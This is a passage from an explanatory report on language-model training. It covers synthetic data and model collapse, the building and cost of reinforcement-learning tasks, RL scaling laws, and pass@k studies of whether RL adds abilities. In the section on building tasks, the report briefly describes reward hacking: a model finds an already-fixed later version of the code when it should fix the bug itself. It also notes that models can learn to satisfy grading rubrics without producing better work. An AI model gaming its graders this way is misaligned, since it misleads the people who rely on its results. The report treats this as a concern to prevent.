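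They explained the difference with a simple linear model. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch at generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line about 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. They also considered a case in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger batch each time, which adds 1/i. The resulting errors, relative to the first generation's, are:

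| Generations | Replace data, same amount each time | Replace data, larger batch each time | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If developers keep all earlier data when they add synthetic data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value. This prevents collapse, but the error can still be up to 64% higher than that of a single fit to real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

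Some theorists expect more harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Kang and colleagues reply that such proofs concern simplified models such as regressions, and they saw no such harm when they mixed rewritten pages with web text. But models trained only on textbook-style chapters, which a model had written from keywords and outlines, did notably worse than models trained on web text. A plausible reason is that rewritten pages keep much of the variety of the human originals, whereas the chapters contain only what the generator tends to write. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training on synthetic data, so their results don't rule out damage that builds up over several.

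Loss of variety is already a problem in practice. When Niklaus and colleagues had a Qwen model write 10,000 mathematics texts, 7,619 began with "Problem:". Another model, SmolLM2, followed the instructions less faithfully, but its texts varied more, and models trained on them performed better.

*Position* (2026) describes catastrophic model collapse as often an artefact of replacing data, though subtler distortions remain a concern. It argues that languages with little human text are the most exposed, because generated text can easily exceed it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists keeping old data and continuing to add real data as remedies. The first is easy because developers still have their earlier crawls, but the second is harder because new pages about recent events come from a web that mixes human and generated writing.

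### Building a task for reinforcement learning

Paying people to write ordinary text can't replace the web, because a trillion words would cost $100 billion at ten cents a word. Developers get more from paying people to build RL tasks, because a model can attempt each task many times and learn from its own attempts.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel. The builders program a working spreadsheet and decide what the model can do in it, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula. Each task consists of an instruction, such as to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. A spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one because it is fairly cheap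 to set up another repository with a bug to fix.

A task's difficulty has to suit the model, because GRPO needs both successes and failures. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

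The grader also has to resist cheating. A model that is supposed to fix a bug might find a later version of the code where programmers have already fixed it. Interviewees called this kind of reward hacking a top concern, and one founder said preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

Experts write the material that requires knowledge of a job. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, they produce example solutions, explain their reasoning and write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Recruiters advertise for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and securities filings, and for management consultants to write market research. The example solutions help a model succeed occasionally, which RL requires.

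### What the tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave broadly consistent prices.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. The estimates come from 18 people, including both buyers and sellers, so they are more useful than a single vendor's price but can't represent the whole market. Barber and Denain also cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves.

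Training a model on a task may cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per run. If a developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize has a commercial interest in arguing that developers should buy better tasks, and a company running its own model may pay less than $15 per million tokens. But the argument is sound, because a faulty $200 task could waste $2,400 of compute.

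Scale AI, a large data supplier, has shifted quickly towards RL. Its head of product for agents and RL environments said in February 2026 that over half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is a vendor's claim about its own orders, and it doesn't show how developers divide their compute, since they can collect web text for pre-training without Scale AI's help.

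Money doesn't yet seem to be the main constraint. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, including making sure that contractors hadn't used a language model to do it. Some subjects also have few experts to hire. The head of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for training models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists is limited. He warned that a company will "just produce slop" if it tries to grow too quickly.

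### Work that is hard to grade or repeat

Suitable training data is scarcest for tasks where no program can judge the quality of the work. Even in coding, a neolab researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed, and the tests don't reward better design. For a legal argument or a marketing plan, developers can have a model grade answers against an expert's rubric. That makes each task more expensive, and the rubric can only reward qualities that the expert thought to include. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the rubric without producing better work.

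A task can be hard to practise even when its result is easy to check. A program can easily check whether an online order went through, yet models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes this mainly to RL's need for many attempts from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying out its checkout page. Developers therefore have to build copies of websites, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of these are too buggy to be useful.

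Long projects, such as running a company for ten years, take years to produce a result. That result depends partly on luck, and the project can't be repeated from the same starting point. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told the publication Transformer that much of the knowledge needed for AI research is only in people's heads or would have to come from experiments that nobody has run yet. Recording experts at work might capture some of it, but he expects that developers would need months of recordings and several attempts to learn how to use them.

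Customers may provide some of the missing judgement without anyone writing a rubric. *What I learned this week* describes how a company with a coding product could keep the version of the code that a user finally accepts and reward its model for producing something similar. Each correction then gives the company information about quality that its tests had missed. Established products have an advantage because they already have users to correct their output. But the model learns only what users accept, so if a user overlooks a security flaw, training will reward the flaw along with the rest of the code.

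## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A developer with a good set of RL tasks can keep training on them for as long as it has compute. Since 2020, developers have been able to estimate roughly how much extra pre-training compute will improve a model, but they had no comparable formula for RL that had been tested at large scale until October 2025. Most of the evidence on RL scaling comes from experiments on mid-sized open models and from a few charts that OpenAI showed when it launched its first reasoning models.

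### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores change with RL compute. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. For comparison, the RL that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips, or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pre-training.

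The team, working mostly at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, from a collection of about 53,000. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and the team recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were right. They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

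R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is, so with a larger B, the model gets from the bottom to the top with a smaller increase in compute.

Suppose a model starts at R₀ = 0.20 and has a ceiling of A = 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

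| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.60 |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16 percentage points, and the third adds only 3.

At high compute, this curve has the same form as the Chinchilla law, where each tenfold increase shrinks the remaining gap by a fixed factor, but the RL gap closes much faster. Ten times more text cuts the data term of the published Chinchilla law by a factor of 1.9. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the exponent B was 1.7, so ten times more RL compute would cut the remaining gap by a factor of about 50. Pass rates and losses are different quantities, but the comparison shows that RL soon stops helping when the model and the problems stay the same.

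The formula applies only under those conditions. In these experiments, more compute meant repeating the same problems. One pass took about 1,500 GPU-hours in most of the smaller runs, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours made roughly ten passes. The ceiling may therefore depend partly on the set of problems. A developer who kept adding harder tasks might reach a higher ceiling, but the team left the question of how the amount of training data affects results to later work.

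### Predicting the longest run

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the initial 1,500, when scores change erratically. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved everything. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run matched its results up to 45,000.

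These predictions are good, but they were easier to make than the number of GPU-hours suggests. On the curve fitted to the longest run, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so its pass rate could rise by only about three percentage points in the second half. For Scout, the corresponding shares are 90% and 98%. A forecast made near the bottom of the curve would be much harder to get right, but much more useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a large run.

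The fitted curve also predicts performance only on problems of the kind the model practised, because the 1,000 held-out test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. When Khatri and colleagues tested the models on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, scores generally rose too. In runs with smaller batches, however, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems, which the curve is fitted to, kept rising.

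### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Changing the training method can raise the ceiling A, or it can bring the model to the same ceiling with less compute. It can be hard to tell which from a small experiment. Suppose a second method for the model in the worked example has a ceiling of only 0.50 but a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours. After 5,000 hours, its pass rate is 0.41, against 0.33 for the first method. The two are level at 22,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours the second method is behind, at 0.49 against 0.56. A developer who compared them after 5,000 hours would choose the wrong one for a long run.

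Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this.

| Training setup | Ceiling (A) | Compute for half the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Final recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with longer attempts allowed (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same, with larger batches (2,048, up from 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Same recipe, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

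Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so the team treats a difference below 0.02 as noise. Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by more than that, but the model then needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The larger model helped most and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, though each step also takes more compute when a larger model is run outside training.

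One of the biggest gains came from calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which took almost no extra compute. In this kind of RL, one program generates the attempts and another updates the model, and small rounding differences make them compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the usual rule for limiting each update also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

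Other choices, such as how to average over attempts of different lengths and whether to divide the advantage by a standard deviation, mainly affected speed. Whether a batch contained many attempts at a few problems or a few attempts at many made little difference to speed or ceiling.

The distinction between choices that affect speed and choices that affect the ceiling isn't strict. The paper's summary says that the method for keeping generation and training in step mostly affects speed, but its appendix says that this choice also moves the ceiling. In one comparison, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling too. But when the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly every version ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other choices were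 in place. Several of the choices seem to prevent the same kinds of instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

The gains from RL also depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models with different pre-training losses after the same amount of RL compute. Models with a lower loss did better, and the link became more consistent as RL compute increased. Pre-training loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before any. This is close to the fair test of Pachocki's claim about latent ability, and the result supports him, because part of a better base model's advantage appears only after RL. A developer can therefore get more from RL by spending more on pre-training.

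### A straight line in place of the S

Several studies in 2026 used a simpler formula, known as the log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + b·ln(C/C_ref)

Each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, and b sets how many. C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The law can't hold forever, because the line eventually rises above 100%. But the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight, so the two formulas can fit the same results equally well.

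In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how soon the two formulas' predictions diverge. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which time each run had used nearly twice the compute covered by the fit.

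The predictions were reliable up to that point for mathematics and for the average over all the tests, but less reliable for individual tests of coding and planning. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with coding problems began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

The gap between the two fits becomes very large at higher compute. On the 2024 AIME exam, the mathematics-only run went from 14% to 33% in 200 steps. The S-shaped fit to these scores levels off at 36%. The log-linear fit rises 3.9 points with each doubling of compute, so it passes 36% within one more doubling and reaches 100% after about 17. Both formulas fit the first 200 steps almost equally well, so those steps alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

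Even the ceiling of a single curve can be poorly determined, and a fitted ceiling means little until the scores have begun to level off. For the second run's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The actual score at step 200 was 36.7%. For the mathematics-only run on the same test, the ceiling was 100% in both fits, and reaching half the predicted gain would have taken far more training than the team had done.

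This experiment is in some ways a harder test than the one by Khatri and colleagues because it includes exams and subjects that the model did not train on. However, it covers much less compute and only one base model. A forecast of one further doubling is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it provides very little evidence about the tenfold and hundredfold increases that Amodei and Ord disagree about.

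### Ranking agents by who beats whom

Part of the difficulty may come from the scores used. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and found that Elo ratings were much easier to predict than average reward. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rank players by their results against one another.

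Their two games, Starpilot and Craftax, have only one player, so the team created contests by comparing agents' rewards. Every agent played the same 1,024 levels. In each pair, the agent with the higher reward on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The team calculated ratings from these results. An agent's average reward can jump when it discovers a high-reward part of a game, even if it has been improving steadily until then. Its rating changes more smoothly because it depends only on how often the agent does better than others.

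In Starpilot, the ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and in Craftax by 224. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about four levels out of five. The team fitted these lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At ten times the largest budget, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times, they were off by about 11 points, and the agents in both games were weaker than predicted. Predictions of average reward were much worse, especially in Craftax.

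An Elo rating only compares agents with one another, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a model will fix a bug or pass an exam. The agents were also tiny networks that learned from scratch. Still, the experiment suggests that some irregular RL results come from the way researchers score tasks.

The Craftax researchers doubt that a single scaling law covers every RL environment. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one at one budget, but the larger one regained the lead at a higher budget. Their explanation is that agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely gave up fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon for greater rewards. Because the agents replaced one skill with another, the larger network's extra capacity was temporarily of little use. A language model training on many kinds of task could have similar irregularities, which an average would hide.

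### How Ord read OpenAI's charts

None of these studies used a leading commercial model. Ord tried to measure RL scaling at the frontier from OpenAI's published charts. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it showed two graphs of AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against the compute used to answer. It had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but a later version of the chart confirmed that each axis covered a factor of 100.

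| Hundredfold increase in | AIME score before | AIME score after |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute | 33% | 66% |
| Inference compute | 20% | 80% |

Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope for RL was about half as steep as for inference. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute (two tenfold increases) or 10,000 times as much RL compute (four). These figures are rounded. If each hundredfold increase in RL compute added 33 points, the same 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much.

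A chart from the launch of o3 supports the estimate. It combined the training of o1 and o3, and showed the score on a version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord also compared how many tokens successive models needed to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens. This agrees with his estimate that increasing RL tenfold should be worth increasing inference by the square root of ten, or about threefold. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software test and a set of difficult science questions. This would fit his estimate if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL as o3, which is an assumption.

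His much larger estimate, that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation, also relies on two earlier studies, one of them about board games. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the thousandfold increase becomes a millionfold one. The result is sensitive to that ratio, and if RL needed only one and a half times as many, the increase would be about 32,000-fold.

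### One bit at the end of a long attempt

A month earlier, Ord had proposed a reason to expect poor returns, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

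In pre-training, 10,000 tokens provide about 30,000 bits of information, while a single RL attempt of that length provides at most one bit. If the attempt takes a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, the ratio rises to about three million to one.

Each result provides a full bit of information on average only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.54 bits when the model succeeds once in eight attempts, and to 0.14 when it succeeds 2% of the time. The hardest tasks therefore tend to provide the least information and use the most compute. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says of projects that would take a month that one bit of learning per month is "a slow way to make progress."

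The comparison overstates what pre-training can teach, because much of the information in a text is unpredictable detail. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, Chinchilla's loss was 0.16 above the floor, or about 0.23 bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens contain about 2,300 bits that a better model could learn to predict. Pre-training still has a large advantage, but the ratio is about a thirteenth of Ord's.

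Some bits are also more useful to a model than others. Ord accepts that learning whether a proof worked may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. RL's success since 2024 suggests that this is right. A few well-chosen bits could teach models which of their existing methods to use, though so few could hardly have taught them mathematics from nothing.

This argument also does not fully explain Ord's measurements. If RL provided a fixed ten-thousandth of the information per unit of compute, developers would need 10,000 times more compute to get started, but each later doubling could help as much as a doubling of pre-training. On a logarithmic graph, the line would move to the right and keep its slope. RL's disadvantage has to grow during training to produce a shallower line.

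Longer attempts could have that effect. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps completed, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times the compute then allows only 10 times as many steps, and the line is half as steep. DeepSeek's R1-Zero did write longer attempts as training went on. A developer could limit the length, but Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer attempts raises the ceiling.

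Another remedy is to give the model more than one bit of information per attempt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes denser rewards, which score a model more often during a task, and separate models that judge each step of its reasoning. These judges take compute to run, and their mistakes can mislead the model. Ord thinks partial credit could help but doubts a model would get more than a few useful bits from it. Even ten bits per attempt would leave RL far behind pre-training on this measure, so denser rewards would have to work mainly by identifying which steps to reinforce.

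### Does the exchange rate hold?

The estimate that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute rests on very few measurements, all from OpenAI's models and mostly from one exam. The exam, the 2024 AIME, has 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Other companies keep their training curves private, so Ord could not check them. He argues that none of these companies can be scaling much better than OpenAI, because their models are about equally good. But companies could reach similar scores with different mixtures of pre-training, RL and inference, so similar scores are only weak evidence that they get similar returns from RL.

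The open experiments also show that the slope varies widely. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the fitted curve rises from 10% to 90% of the total gain between about 3,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, a thirteenfold increase in compute, and is nearly flat after that. Ord's charts show a slower climb over a much wider range. The models, problems and tests all differ, so neither result gives a general rate at which compute improves ability. Ord assumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve. If so, the returns on RL would eventually be worse than he estimated unless the developer changed the model, the tasks or the method.

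A second difficulty is that the gains from RL and inference depend on each other. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model probably built on the same base. RL improved the scores a little at the same number of tokens, but it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which produced most of the improvement. Ord counts this larger gain as coming from inference, which is reasonable for working out who pays, because every user needs the longer reasoning to get the gain. But without RL, the extra tokens would have helped much less. If further RL lets models work usefully for hours on tasks they would otherwise abandon, no amount of extra inference on the older model would be an adequate substitute.

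Training also has an economic advantage that the ratio leaves out, since all users share its cost. Suppose a company has spent one unit on pre-training and one on RL, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4. Increasing RL tenfold costs nine more units. By Ord's estimate, the new model needs about a third as many tokens for the same scores, so the company saves two-thirds of its running costs. The extra training pays for itself if the company would otherwise have spent more than 13.5 units on running the model at that level of performance. The next tenfold increase would cost 90 units, so running costs would otherwise have to exceed 135 units. The first increase might make sense for a very popular model, but the second would be much harder to justify. This agrees with Ord's expectation of another jump or two, but the stopping point depends as much on the model's popularity as on the scaling curve.

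RL methods have also improved since OpenAI trained o1. The recipe by Khatri and colleagues reached a higher ceiling than their versions of four published methods. One of these, their version of the GRPO recipe behind DeepSeek-R1, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Their precision fix raised the ceiling of an early recipe by nine points. At the slope of the o1 chart, a nine-point gain would take about three and a half times more RL compute. The tests differ, so this only illustrates the scale, but a handful of such improvements could help as much as one or two of the tenfold compute increases that Ord thought would soon become too expensive. Researchers can't produce such improvements at will, though, and the better recipe still has a ceiling.

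### What the 2026 models add

There is little public evidence from newer commercial models. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. The reported results showed no sign of a ceiling, but they covered only the training tasks, and a log-linear trend over a limited range can be the middle of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because later steps use more of it if the model's attempts get longer.

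The clearest evidence on RL from OpenAI is still the older comparison between GPT-4o and o3, because their pre-training losses were almost equal. OpenAI's later models kept scoring higher, but their pre-training loss fell too, so their scores don't show whether RL alone was still helping, and they don't refute Ord's forecast for RL.

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which sets a rough limit on how much RL compute they used. If that total includes RL, a model whose pre-training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used at most four times as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Anthropic's models improved a good deal that year without needing a hundred times as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Because they didn't use that much, they provide no evidence about what it would achieve.

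## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, as Pachocki thinks, its gains end once the model can solve on the first attempt every problem that its base model can solve at all. If RL can add abilities, as Amodei expects, a developer could keep improving the same base model by training it on harder tasks.

### Counting the problems within reach

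Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | In 256 attempts | In 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | over 99.9% |
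| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 10% |

The column for eight attempts also shows how often GRPO has a success to learn from. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will probably solve it within 256, but only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will contain one.

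For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, while pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all. RL can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it has a 50% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves all 100 problems and the trained model only 80. The base model starts to score higher at about 16 attempts.

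### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and were given up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In all three areas, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

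The trained models mostly solved a smaller set of the same problems. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed its scores.

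| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 came after step 150. From then on, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps, so it was probably memorizing them. A larger and more varied set might have prevented much of the fall, but it might not have raised pass@256, which did not rise even in the first 150 steps, when the model was still improving quickly on new problems.

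The team also measured the probability that the base model assigned to solutions written by the RL-trained model. These probabilities were high, similar to those of the base model's own most likely solutions. The test covered only two AIME problems, so it adds little evidence beyond the comparison of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason. They suggest this is because the number of possible texts is so vast. A program learning Go can stumble on new strategies by playing, but a language model that strays far from its usual writing mostly produces nonsense, which earns no reward. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its solutions) solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the RL-trained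 models were not limited by their size.

Even if RL only brings out existing abilities, it still has plenty of room to improve first-attempt scores. In the paper's tests of six RL algorithms, the trained models solved 24–28% of the new problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. If better RL let the model solve all of that 69% on the first attempt, its score would more than double without any new ability.

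### Correct answers by luck

Pass@k for mathematics normally checks only the final answer, which a model can get right through bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random, with 1,024 attempts per problem, would be expected to get about 64% of the exam right. Base models also benefit more from lucky guesses because their attempts vary more, while a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from extra attempts.

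Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true for 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On the AIME, after they removed questions that were easy to guess, the base model had a soundly reasoned solution for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. So the base models' successes were not mostly luck, although the AIME sample is tiny.

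The base models also caught up in coding, and those results are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. For mathematics, Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others which found that judging the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison between base and RL-trained models.

### How training narrows the answers

A model could become better on average and still lose solutions, because the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations must add up to 1. When training makes one continuation more likely, others become less likely, including correct ones that the model didn't sample during training.

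Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%. The common method appears in 94% of groups of eight attempts, and the rare one in 15%. Most updates therefore strengthen the common method and weaken the rare one. This does no harm on this problem, but if the change carries over to a problem that only the rare method can solve, the model may stop solving it.

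Cheng and colleagues looked for such a change in Qwen3-14B after RL on mathematics. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, and the trained model used the same method in all 16 answers.

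But 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL may have added a new ability, or it may have promoted rare methods the base model already had. A method that the base model uses in 2% of its answers has a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

The narrowing also slows down RL. If a model's attempts at a problem are nearly the same, they usually all succeed or all fail, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Researchers track the narrowing with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, calls an early fall in entropy "entropy collapse" and reports that making the model sample more randomly only delayed it.

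The Nvidia team had more success with changes to the training. They let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more than usual, and skipped problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. They also kept a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the penalty didn't halt progress.

The loss of variety in outputs explains only part of the result in Yue and colleagues' study. When they made an RL-trained model sample more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

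### Longer training on more kinds of task

The best-known contrary result is *ProRL* (2025), also from Nvidia, which reported that prolonged RL lets a model solve problems its base model could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improvement came on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did badly.

*Scaling Up RL* describes the same kind of training in detail. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

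The large gain on puzzles fits ProRL's claim that RL adds most where a model starts out weak. But these scores are all for single attempts, so they can't show whether the starting model would have solved the same puzzles with a few hundred tries. Distillation had also already trained the starting model to reason at length, so the result is not a pure test of RL on a base model.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They gave one copy the usual 16 attempts per problem and another copy 512.

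| Training | Extra hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a limit of RL. In a group of 512 attempts, a correct method that the model uses 2% of the time almost always appears, so training can strengthen it. In their simulation of a single-token choice with 10,000 correct options, training with small groups made some correct options less likely, while training with very large groups made all of them more likely.

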